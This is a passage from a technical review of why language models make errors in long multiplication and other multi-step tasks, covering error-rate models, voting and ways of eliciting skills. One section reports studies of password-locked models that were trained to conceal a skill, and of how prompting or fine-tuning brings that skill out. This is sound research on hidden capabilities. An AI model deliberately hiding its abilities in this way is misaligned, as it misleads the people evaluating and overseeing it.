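The planted errors may also affect a model differently from its own errors. Wu and colleagues found large differences between the two when they tested correction in multiplication. In the running-sum experiment, a history with many random errors might lead the model to continue as if the task weren't addition, whereas a single carry slip in a long product would not.

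### Model size, thinking and voting

Larger models were much less affected by context length. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100. But their accuracy still fell when Sinha and colleagues added errors to the history, so size alone did not prevent self-conditioning.

Thinking prevented self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, probably in part because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step without this training still showed self-conditioning, but their earlier reasoning remained in the context, while the Qwen3 models' did not.

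A model that works out a long product in one response needs its earlier rows and sums, and any mistake in them stays in its context. The Qwen3 result shows that thinking can protect a model from wrong answers on earlier turns, but it doesn't show the same for mistakes in the model's current working.

Thinking also lets a model do many more steps in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues named several words at once, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up the numbers for more than six words without written working. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the constant-rate model, GPT-5's result works out to about one lasting error in 9,800 steps.

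Sinha and colleagues considered whether larger models do better because they contain several internal circuits for the same operation, whose errors average out. They imitated this by sampling many answers from Gemma 3 12B at each turn and taking the most common one. This improved accuracy only slightly, and by less than using a larger model did.

If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of nine answers would be wrong only about once in 30,000 turns. The small gain from voting suggests that the samples often contained the same mistake, and that some turns were consistently hard for the model. The fairly low temperature (the setting that controls randomness) may also have made the answers more alike.

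Telling models to check their earlier total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy later collapsed. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked better. This suits a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total, but in long multiplication the model needs each row until it has added that row.

### Self-conditioning and the chance of a perfect calculation

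If any mistake ruins the product, self-conditioning cannot affect the success rate, because it begins only after the first mistake. Every hazard in the formula for success is already conditional on the earlier steps being right. The same is true of the running sum, where the models' success rate counted only runs without a mistake. The rapid fall in that rate must therefore come from mistakes made when all the earlier steps were right.

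But self-conditioning can distort an estimate of the step error rate. Suppose a model makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 steps while its working is correct, and in 1 of every 100 after its first mistake. Over 800 steps, it will average about three new errors per calculation, or 1 in 260 steps. With that error rate, p^N predicts a success rate of 5%. The true rate is 45%, because only the error rate before the first mistake affects whether a calculation succeeds.

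Self-conditioning matters more when a model can correct its mistakes, because the wrong line may stay in its context and could make later steps less reliable. The error rate at each step would then depend on earlier corrected mistakes as well as on position. None of these experiments measured this effect in multiplication.

### Noise in attention

Raju and Netrapalli attribute wrong tokens to small errors in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. Most steps in written arithmetic need only a few digits, but the model may also give a little weight to irrelevant ones. They propose that these small errors add up as the input gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Their explanation does not give each step its own chance of failure.

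To get a formula, they consider the largest error that occurs while the model writes its output. They treat it as a vector with q independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution that widens with the length of the task. An answer is right if the vector stays shorter than the threshold. The resulting accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2)

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the share of answers that are entirely right.
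- c is the length of the task, such as the number of digits in an operand.
- r is the noise level. It compares the size of the errors at c = 1 with the threshold.
- q is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong.
- α sets how fast the noise grows with length. It would be ½ if the small errors were unrelated, and 1 if they pushed in the same direction.
- γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity.

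Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, which leaves r and q as the two parameters to fit. Here r is not the share of repaired errors, and q is not the failure rate of a close carry.

With q = 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.01, accuracy is 98% at 5 digits, 63% at 10, 22% at 20 and 6% at 40. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks because errors below the threshold have no effect. Raju and Netrapalli point out that each time the model writes a token, it rounds its internal state to a definite digit, which removes small errors.

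For long tasks, the formula predicts a power law, meaning that doubling the length always divides accuracy by about the same number. When y is small, γ(q/2, y) is close to y^(q/2) divided by q/2. Since y is proportional to c^(−2α), accuracy is proportional to c^(−αq). The paper's appendix gives this result, but the main text gives c^(−2αq), which appears to be a mistake. In the example, going from 20 digits to 40 divides accuracy by 3.6. For very long tasks, the appendix's exponent gives a factor of 4, and the main text's gives a factor of 16.

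### The multiplication test

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. On the multiplications by 7869, they report a good fit for all three models. The 50% lengths in the table follow from the fitted values of r and q.

| Model and prompt | r | q | Length at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.022 | 2.5 | 8 digits |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.017 | 5.5 | 8 digits |
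| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0079 | 4.8 | 12 digits |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, polynomial prompt | 0.0038 | 4.6 | 17 digits |

The polynomial prompt was meant to reduce the noise by labeling every digit with its place. The model rewrote 7869 as 9 + 6x + 8x² + 7x³ and did the same with the other number. It then multiplied the polynomials, listed the coefficient for each power of x, and carried the tens from one coefficient to the next. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with this prompt than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary one.

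The improvement is consistent with the attention account, but the prompt changed several other things. It replaced the shifted rows with a different method, required more written working, and added an instruction to check for missing or repeated digits. Labels may also prevent misalignment in particular. A prompt that only added labels to the schoolbook rows would be a better test.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which made its errors erratic. To check this, they gave it a fixed procedure that avoided the word "addition" and had it split the numbers into digits, pair them up, add each pair and carry. The formula fitted when the model was given this procedure.

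Misalignment could also explain this failure. It was the main source of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, and a procedure that pairs the digits explicitly should help prevent it. The fitted value of q is also a problem for the attention account, because it was 0.56 even with the fixed procedure, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

### Do the noise model and the coin-flip model conflict?

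The coin-flip model fits close carries well. This result concerns a different question from Raju and Netrapalli's rejection of a constant, independent error rate, though the two seem to contradict each other.

Bie and colleagues tested only sums with 15 close carries, so a steady hazard within those sums does not show that the hazard is the same at other lengths. A model might fail on 2% of close carries in every part of a 40-digit sum and on 4% in every part of an 80-digit sum. The coin-flip model would then fit each length separately, but a single rate would not predict accuracy at both.

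The studies also count different errors. The coin-flip test left out misaligned answers, while Raju and Netrapalli counted every wrong answer. Bie and colleagues asked for just the sum, whereas the multiplication prompt asked for the partial products first. A model could make independent close-carry mistakes and also have a misalignment risk that varies with length.

The accounts disagree about whether errors within one answer are independent. Raju and Netrapalli argue that if a model misreads an early token, the same fault contributes to errors throughout the output, which should make mistakes cluster in the same answers. Bie and colleagues found that answers with a close-carry mistake usually needed only a few edits, which suggests isolated slips. For close carries in addition, the evidence favors independence, but no one has run a comparable test on multiplication with written working.

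A power law doesn't require noise in attention, either. Suppose that errors are independent within each problem, but that some problems have a higher error rate than others. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean ε, the average success rate over N steps is about

success = 1/(1 + εN)

With a mean error rate of 1%, this model predicts an average accuracy of 50% at 100 steps and 9% at 1,000, compared with 37% and 0.004% under a constant error rate. Average accuracy falls more slowly because the language model still solves the easy problems after it has begun to fail on nearly all the others.

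### Telling an exponential from a power law

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, describes whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open question. For multiplication and addition, though, the competing curves make different predictions, which the table compares after setting each curve to 50% accuracy at the same length. The two noise columns use the fitted values for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7869 times a longer number and for Gemini 2.5 Flash on plain addition.

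| Length compared with the 50% length | Constant rate | Noise formula, multiplication (q = 4.8) | Noise formula, addition (q = 1.54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 71% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| 4 times | 6% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 8 times | 0.4% | 0.009% | 2.5% |

Short products are far better than long ones for telling the constant-rate model from the noise formula. At half the 50% length, 200 attempts should give about 142 correct answers under the constant-rate model and 199 under the noise formula. The constant-rate model's exponential curve eventually falls below the noise formula's power law, but only at about 20 times the 50% length. At that length, both predict about one correct answer in a million, so no practical test could measure the difference.

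A high success rate on short products would be evidence against a constant error rate, but not necessarily for a power law. If the error rate rose steadily with each step, accuracy would also stay high at first, at 84% for calculations half as long as those with 50% accuracy. Accuracy would eventually fall faster than under either a constant rate or a power law.

Addition is better suited to testing the power law itself. The fit for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives 50% accuracy at about 20 digits. At 160 digits, the noise formula predicts about 25 correct sums in 1,000, while a constant error rate predicts about 4. The existing fits don't establish how accuracy declines at these lengths. On another task, where the model repeatedly multiplies a number and adds to it, Raju and Netrapalli fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash's results about equally well with α = 1 and α = ½. Yet for long tasks, accuracy falls as c^(−14)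 in the first fit and as c^(−26.5) in the second.

Repeating the same problems would show whether some are harder than others. If a model gets half of all products right and every attempt is an independent draw, it should get the same product right twice in a row 25% of the time. If the numbers in the problem fully determine the outcome, it should do so 50% of the time. Raju and Netrapalli's account predicts a rate closer to 50%, because it treats the error as a fixed result of the input.

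The most direct evidence would come from where the first mistake occurs in written products of several lengths. An experimenter could compare the same kind of step, such as a close carry in the second running sum, in 5-digit and 20-digit products. A higher hazard in the longer products would mean that length itself makes the step less reliable. If the hazards were equal, they could add irrelevant text before the step to test whether a longer context has an effect when the numbers stay the same length. Serval added such text in the bookkeeping task, and the count, which had been perfect over 8,000 steps, went wrong in every run.

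## Whether models know every step and are only unreliable

A model that makes one slip in 800 steps has done the other 799 correctly, so it seems natural to say that it knows how to multiply. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. The model can state the method of long multiplication correctly.
2. It gets each step right when it does that step alone.
3. Its mistakes are scattered, not systematic.

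The conclusion is that the model knows how to multiply and is only unreliable. This also depends on the assumption that a model that knows the method and can do each step can combine the steps, which some researchers deny.

### Stating the method

Language models can usually describe long multiplication, and many can write a program that performs it. But textbooks and websites explain the method so often that a model could repeat the description without being able to carry out the steps.

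Puzzles with long solutions help separate these two abilities. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) included a strategy for this puzzle in the prompt. Models most often suggested the same strategy when the prompt didn't include one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes earlier work in which models did little better on such puzzles when the prompt included the strategy, although the same models could write a Python function that produced the whole solution.

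These models evidently didn't fail for lack of a strategy, so the first premise is plausible. But it proves little, because a model that describes a method correctly won't necessarily execute it correctly. When asked for only the answer, a model may not even use the method it would describe, as Llama 2-13B's apparent rounding suggests.

### Doing one step at a time

Models can look perfect or nearly perfect on single steps. The four small models that overlooked wrong equations in word problems completed every single-digit sum correctly, and the models in the running-sum experiment made almost no errors on addition alone.

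But "nearly perfect" is not precise enough for a long calculation. A model with a 1% error rate per step has about a 60% chance of getting 50 test steps right in a row, but it would almost never get 800 right. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 single steps without a mistake.

Testing a step alone also leaves out the work of finding its inputs. If the question is 7 × 8 + 3, the experimenter has already found the two digits and the carry. In a full calculation, the model has to find them among hundreds of other digits, so single-step tests provide little evidence about how accurately it copies digits.

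One way to check whether a model knows every step and is only unreliable is to multiply its accuracies on the separate steps and compare the result with its accuracy on the whole task. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time should get 45% of 20-digit products right. If it gets fewer right, the difference is called a compositionality gap. Pushkin and Abbé cite studies that found such gaps in factual questions, mathematics and puzzles, and one that found that the gap didn't narrow in larger models. A gap doesn't prove that a model can't combine steps, because a longer context can also make each step less reliable.

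### The dispute over composition

Dziri and colleagues argue that the models they tested have probably memorized single operations but "fail to plan and compose" them. They base this partly on their count of local and propagation errors.

Critics reply that these error categories assume a correct plan. Suppose a model computing 1234 × 5678 reaches the digit 6 but multiplies by 7 again and correctly writes 8638. The inputs and arithmetic are right, but the row is wrong. None of the categories, including local and propagation errors, covers this mistake, but the later sums would count as propagation errors. A high count of propagation errors could therefore come from a bad plan or from one arithmetic slip in a good plan.

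The theoretical part of the same paper gives the critics further support. Dziri and colleagues consider a calculation with n independent parts, each wrong with probability ε, and show that the chance of a wrong answer is greater than

(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − ε)^n)

where c is a limit on how often wrong parts still combine to give the right answer. The proof assumes that the model combines the parts perfectly. If c is zero, the expression is simply the failure rate in the constant-rate model. Accuracy can therefore collapse on long products even if the model has no difficulty with composition.

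Dziri and colleagues' training results are better evidence for their view. GPT-3, fine-tuned on multiplication problems with the steps written out, was almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. If the error rate per step were constant, a model that gets 99% of three-digit by two-digit products right would still get about 97% of four-digit by four-digit products right. Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products without the steps, and continued long after accuracy had leveled off, but it still failed on larger sizes.

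They also found that the partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong answers. They take this as a sign of pattern matching. Small digits and zeros could produce the same correlation, because calculations that contain them may be both easier and more common.

Sinha and colleagues instead attribute the failures to execution, based on their running-sum experiment, and Raju and Netrapalli do the same in their account of noise in attention. Both explanations allow for a model that has the right method and still fails.

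The fine-tuned GPT-3 probably lacked a general method, but that conclusion doesn't apply to all language models. Three models in Mohsenvand's comparison had perfect scores on 20-digit products. If they didn't use a calculator, they must have combined hundreds of operations correctly.

Whether an error counts as a failure of composition or of execution also depends partly on how the terms are defined. A model that multiplies by 7 instead of 6 has miscopied a digit, which seems like an execution failure, but it has also done the wrong step next, which could count as a composition failure. The same is true when a model writes a row in the wrong columns.

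### Whether models learn the schoolbook steps

The argument assumes that "each step" means a step of the schoolbook method. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shattered Compositionality* that small transformers don't learn the parts of arithmetic in the schoolbook order. Most of their networks had about 10.6 million parameters. One task was to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, as in one row of a long multiplication.

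Networks trained to add four numbers of up to three digits learned the leftmost digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units digit first.

This is probably because the leading digits are easier to guess from partial information. In 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, the hundreds digits add up to 16, so the answer must begin with 1. The answer's units digit depends on all four units digits, and knowing three of them doesn't narrow it down.

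Zhao and colleagues tested how much the lower digits depended on the higher ones. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit, the network failed to learn the other three. They then used correct answers but gave the network no training signal for the thousands digit. The error rate on the other three digits stayed near 90%, the same as random guessing.

In the multiplication task, the networks learned the units digit early, while accuracy at the other end spread from the leading digit toward the middle.

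Zhao and colleagues saw the same order for addition in larger networks, both in one with about 100 million parameters and in Pythia-1B, a language model that they fine-tuned on the task. Two formats of written working changed the order, but not to the schoolbook order.

The order of learning doesn't show how the finished network calculates, because a network could learn the leading digits first and still end up computing every carry correctly. Zhao and colleagues did not examine the internal operations, but their results weaken the second premise. A model that correctly writes 1234 × 8 = 9872 on one line may not have computed 4 × 8 and carried the 3. It can produce rows reliably without having learned the steps that a person would use.

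Zhao and colleagues also found that partly learned skills can interfere with each other. In a sorting task, networks sometimes mixed digits from two numbers, for example turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. These errors occurred in 6.6% of cases when two digit comparisons gave opposite results and in 3.6% when they agreed.

To look for similar weaknesses in language models, Zhao and colleagues took 50 school word problems and added as many as six clauses, each with another quantity to include in the sum. All ten models became less accurate as the problems grew. A constant error rate per step would produce that decline, but the models also commonly left out a term or used it twice. Zhao and colleagues note that this resembles the mixing errors but doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

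### Slips and bugs

The third premise contrasts scattered mistakes with systematic ones. Research on children's arithmetic has more useful terms, "slip" and "bug". A slip is a mistake in carrying out a procedure the person knows, so they will usually get it right on another try. A bug is a fault in the procedure itself, and it produces the same kind of mistake whenever the faulty part is needed.

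*Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) described a computer system for explaining why a student makes a mistake, whereas a simpler test would only identify it. Brown and VanLehn later reported that such systems had analyzed thousands of students and produced a large catalogue of subtraction bugs.

A summary page, *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, describes a student who always borrows from the leftmost column. This works in two-digit subtraction, where the leftmost column is the one next to the units. In 365 − 109, however, the student would borrow from the 3 instead of the 6 and get 166 instead of 256. A student with this bug could still get a perfect score on two-digit problems, and a model's perfect score on short products could likewise hide a fault that appears only in longer ones.

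Errors at close carries resemble both slips and bugs. A model with a bug that turned every column sum of 9 into 10 would fail at the first such column. In the coin-flip test, models often handled several close carries correctly before failing at one, as expected of slips. But like bugs, the errors follow a clear pattern, since they occur where the sum is next to the carry threshold.

Misalignment in addition, the counterpart of a shifted row in long multiplication, also follows a pattern but doesn't happen every time. It seems to depend partly on how a number splits into tokens. A model that misaligned every 98-digit sum and no 99-digit sum would have a bug that depends on length, but a difference in failure rates suggests a slip that is more likely at some lengths.

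"Scattered" can mean that mistakes have no pattern, or that a mistake usually doesn't recur when the model tries the same step again. The first meaning is false of close carries and misalignment, and only the second supports the claim that the model knows the step.

Repeated attempts can test it, provided that the model's output varies. With greedy decoding, a slip would look like a bug.

Error patterns also call for caution, because with enough rules, almost any wrong answer will match one. Brown and VanLehn call their catalogue of bugs ad hoc because they chose the most open-ended language they could find for describing them. This concern applies less to the rules that Bie and colleagues used for close carries and misalignment, since random answers would rarely have matched them.

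### The voting test

If a model makes independent slips, it can remove most of them by trying each step several times and keeping the most common answer. With three attempts, at least two have to be wrong to spoil the step. If each attempt fails with probability ε, the chance of this is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

At ε = 1%, it comes to 0.03%. Over 800 steps, the chance of a correct product then rises from 0.03% to about 79%.

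Voting doesn't help with a mistake that the model makes most of the time. The table compares three error patterns over 800 steps, assuming that all wrong attempts at a step give the same answer.

| How the model fails | One attempt per step | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step fails 1% of the time | 0.03% | 79% | 99.999% |
| 16 steps fail half the time, the rest never | 0.0015% | 0.0015% | 0.0015% |
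| One step fails 60% of the time, the rest never | 40% | 35% | 27% |

The first two patterns have the same average step error rate, 1%, but voting almost eliminates failures in one and has no effect in the other. In the third, voting makes the model worse because the wrong answer is more common. You therefore can't tell from an average step error rate whether a model's mistakes are slips.

Voting can also hide a bug that the model applies only some of the time. If a faulty procedure produces an error in 20% of attempts, a majority vote over nine attempts will nearly always be right. The test shows whether the model's most common answer is right, but it doesn't show why the other attempts fail.

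### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They called OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini separately for each move, giving it the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to reply with the next move and the new position. They repeated the call until one reply had three more votes than any other.

If each attempt is right with probability p and all the wrong attempts agree, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

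p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving the whole puzzle would be practically zero without voting, about 35% with a lead of two votes, and 99.9% with a lead of three. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Before this run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move was wrong both times. At an error rate of about 1 in 1,000, each run would have contained roughly ten errors. If these errors had been systematic, most would have appeared in both runs. Since none of roughly ten errors recurred, the chance of an error recurring is probably below about 26%, so most of the errors were slips.

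Some moves were harder than others, though, and one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. Two of the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print for it mistook disk 14, which was at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Both replies had read the list for another peg in the right direction. They wrote disk 13 at opposite ends of the list for disk 14's peg, so they counted as votes for different answers, which may have helped the right answer win.

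Long replies were also wrong more often. The error rate was around 10% for replies of more than about 700 tokens and roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The system discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. When Meyerson and colleagues kept such replies and repaired the format, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if their errors were independent.

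Tower of Hanoi is an unusually favorable case. Every move follows the same short rule, and a program passes the current position from one call to the next. In long multiplication, the model has to do several kinds of steps and find rows it wrote much earlier.

An appendix to the paper reports a test of a more general system on multiplication. GPT-4.1 mini split each problem into two simpler ones, repeated this up to a fixed depth, then solved the parts and combined the results. At every stage, it generated several candidates, and a vote decided which to use. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates, reaching 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on products of two six-digit numbers.

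The model had to find its own way of splitting the problem here, so its success is some evidence that it can plan as well as execute. But the votes came from further calls in which the model compared the candidates, so the gain could come partly from recognizing a good answer. The gain therefore doesn't show how many of the original errors were independent slips.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

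Pushkin and Abbé found a puzzle on which voting soon stopped working. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of n pieces each in a single row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again gave the strategy, and the model made each move in a separate call. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the whole puzzle in 50 runs.

| Pieces in each block | Moves | One attempt per move | With voting | With lookahead |
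|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

The larger puzzle has only 25 more moves. If every move had the same error rate, success with voting should have fallen from 76% to about 72%, but it fell to 16%.

The difference came from a few hard moves. On most moves, o4-mini made almost no mistakes, but with 12 or more pieces in each block it got some moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 pieces. More votes can't help with such a move, because most of the model's votes are wrong. Voting works in Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks because o4-mini's error rate there was at most 8% on any move.

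Different models had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty didn't come from the puzzle alone. A hard move also wasn't always beyond the model's ability. Pushkin and Abbé had the model write eight moves at a time instead of one, sometimes starting from the position before the hard move. This lookahead slightly reduced o4-mini's accuracy on easy moves but improved it on the hardest ones. They suggest that the model can correct a wrong move because it leads to contradictions a few moves later.

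A model that gets nearly all single steps right may still consistently fail on a few. But consistent failure on a step tested alone doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, because some steps may be easier with the surrounding calculation in view.

There are signs of hard steps in arithmetic too. After small models flagged a mistake in a multiplication, they often wrote the same wrong line again, and voting helped Gemma 3 only slightly in the running-sum experiment. A direct test would give the model correct inputs for each row and sum, ask for the result many times, and record every answer. One wrong answer in 50 attempts at a row would suggest a slip, but if the same wrong value appeared 40 times, voting would select it.

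### What it takes to have a capability

Even with complete data of this kind, people could disagree about whether an unreliable model "knows how" to multiply. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They use "tried" loosely and don't assume that models are agents.

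Harding and Sharadin treat reliability as part of the evidence for a capability. They imagine a model that picks every token at random. It could produce any correct answer by luck, but saying that it can do arithmetic would make little sense. On this view, "it can multiply but lacks reliability" is close to a contradiction unless the claim names a task and conditions. A model may be able to multiply four-digit numbers with written working but not 20-digit numbers.

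They also distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A poor prompt can make a capable model fail, so a wrong product under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model can't multiply. This supports part of the argument that models know every step.

A correct answer can also be misleading. If a user tells a model to answer every question with 57 and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct only by coincidence. A correct product with errors in the working raises a similar doubt, because the model may have reached the answer another way.

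Voting makes it unclear whether the test measures the capability of the model or of the whole system. Harding and Sharadin count prompts and sampling methods as conditions under which a model works, but they suggest treating a complex chain of model calls as a new model. By that convention, the million-move solution shows a capability of the whole system that Meyerson and colleagues built. GPT-4.1 mini by itself is capable only of making single moves with few errors.

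*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability more practically, as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar problems, so a single failure doesn't count as a missing capability. This definition works well for close carries. If a model fails on 4% of columns that sum to 9 or 10 but only 0.1% of other columns, it has a specific weakness, even though it gets most close carries right.

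### Calculations that the model does not finish

A model could also fail because it doesn't attempt all the work. It might estimate a sum, skip several rows or stop early, even though it could do every step. Such a model would still have the capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition.

There is little direct evidence for this explanation in multiplication. GPT-5 was much more accurate at its maximal reasoning setting, which shows that it could do more than it did when it reasoned only a little. But the experimenters chose the setting, so the result doesn't show that the model leaves work undone when it is free to continue.

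Pushkin and Abbé did let models decide when to stop. In one version of their puzzles, the model made as many moves as it could in one reply, and the next call continued from there. GPT-5.2 solved more of the harder puzzles this way than with one move per call. Pushkin and Abbé think this is because some replies started from easier positions.

When each call asked for one move, the models couldn't skip any, but they still got the hard moves wrong. Unfinished work therefore can't fully explain those errors, although both OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort and may have thought too little about each move.

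The working in a long multiplication would show whether the model had attempted every step. Suppose a model writes 12 of the 20 rows, all correct, and then gives an answer. The product is wrong even though the step error rate for the rows it wrote is zero. Voting on those rows would change nothing, but asking for the other eight would show whether the model could have finished.

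## How to tell eliciting a skill from teaching one

Elicitation brings out a skill that a model already has, while teaching adds a skill, or information needed for it, that the model lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to elicit a hidden skill, but that teaching an absent one takes more information.

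A model's accuracy before training can't show whether training elicited a skill or taught it. Suppose three models each get none of 100 products of 20-digit numbers right. The first multiplies perfectly but puts commas in its answers, which the scoring program rejects. The second gets 99% of steps right, so it had about a 97% chance of scoring zero on this test. The third has never seen multiplication. Training could raise all three to the same score, but the first would only have to learn to leave out the commas, while the third would have to learn the whole method.

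### Improvement from a prompt alone

Changing a prompt or a setting doesn't change a model's parameters. If the change raises accuracy, the model already had everything it needed except what the new prompt or setting supplied. GPT-5's much higher accuracy at its maximal reasoning setting is a clear case of elicitation, because the setting contains no information about how to multiply.

A prompt that explains a method is harder to classify. The polynomial prompt that helped Gemini 2.5 Flash contained a plan as well as a request for more working. A fair comparison would use a second prompt that asks for equally detailed working but doesn't specify a method. If both prompts helped equally, explaining the method probably added nothing.

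A model may have a skill that no prompt brings out. *The Elicitation Game* tested this with models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, so the skill was known to be present when methods were compared. Prompts without the password brought out the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only fine-tuning brought it out in models trained with a new method of hiding skills. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) describes a similar gap in networks that had not been trained to hide a skill. Ordinary prompts brought out a skill erratically, while other interventions worked across training runs.

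### Few examples or few trained parameters

If a handful of examples produces a large improvement, the examples probably didn't contain the whole skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) supports this reasoning with models that hid known skills unless given a password. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations brought them close to their accuracy with the password on every task except critiquing code. On at least some tasks, 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4.

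The code critiques show that fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a skill that is present. Weak demonstrations have a similar effect. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but stayed below their own best accuracy.

In long multiplication, the number of examples is a misleading measure of training because one example can contain many steps. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits, and a single product of two random 20-digit numbers uses about 77 of them. Training on one such product with every step written out therefore covers most of the times table.

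Counting trained parameters avoids this problem. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), updates that were often smaller than a kilobyte performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning, but only with reinforcement learning on large models. An update that small seems unlikely to contain a new ability to reason.

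A kilobyte, about 8,000 bits, could contain a good deal of arithmetic, though. Listing the 36 products of pairs of digits from 2 to 9, ignoring order, takes about 230 bits. The network that multiplied very long numbers correctly had only 321 parameters, although it also relied on its special layout.

Whether 100 parameters could store the times table depends on how much each can hold. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models, or 360 bits for 100 parameters. Estimates are lower for adapters, small sets of parameters that methods such as LoRA add and train while leaving the original model unchanged. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, found a couple of bits per trainable parameter, and the figure depended more on where the parameters were than on how many there were. In *Hallucination is a Consequence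 of Space-Optimality* (2026), adapters that learned 10,000 identification numbers or book numbers stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold at most 27 bits.

A small update is better evidence of elicitation when the skill takes a lot of information to describe. Long multiplication takes very little, so even a one-kilobyte update might be enough to teach it.

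### Success among many samples

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability a, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − a)^k

A model that sometimes solves a problem before training can already produce the solution, so training that makes it succeed more often looks like elicitation. If the model fails in many attempts before training and succeeds afterward, the training looks like teaching. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is very unlikely to guess the product of two 20-digit numbers, which has 39 or 40 digits. One correct product is therefore good evidence of skill, provided that the model had no calculator.

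A lack of correct products is much weaker evidence. The table applies the constant-rate model to two step accuracies.

| Step accuracy | Digits in each operand | One attempt | At least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 13% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 20 | 0.03% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 20 | 45% | Nearly 100% |

Whether pass@64 suggests that training created a skill can depend on the length of the test problems. Suppose training raises step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. On 20-digit products, pass@64 rises from 2% to nearly 100%, which could suggest that the skill is new. On ten-digit products, the model almost always succeeds within 64 attempts even before training, which suggests it already had the skill.

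More attempts would eventually reveal the skill at 20 digits, but the model would need about 2,150 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one correct product. Testing the model on single steps or shorter products takes far less compute.

Pass@k also depends on whether the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose every addition is right and 1% of digit products are wrong on average. In one model, any digit product can fail at random. In another, 7 × 8 is always wrong, 8 × 7 is right, and so is everything else. On random 20-digit products, they would get these results:

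| Wrong digit products | One attempt | At least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Any pair, at random | 1.8% | 69% |
| Always 7 × 8 | 23% | 23% |

The model that always gets 7 × 8 wrong has the higher pass@1 because some problems don't require that product. More attempts don't help it with the problems that do. Comparing pass@1 with pass@64 therefore gives some information about the kind of mistake, although pass@64 alone can't show whether a model has the skill.

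### Transfer to longer operands

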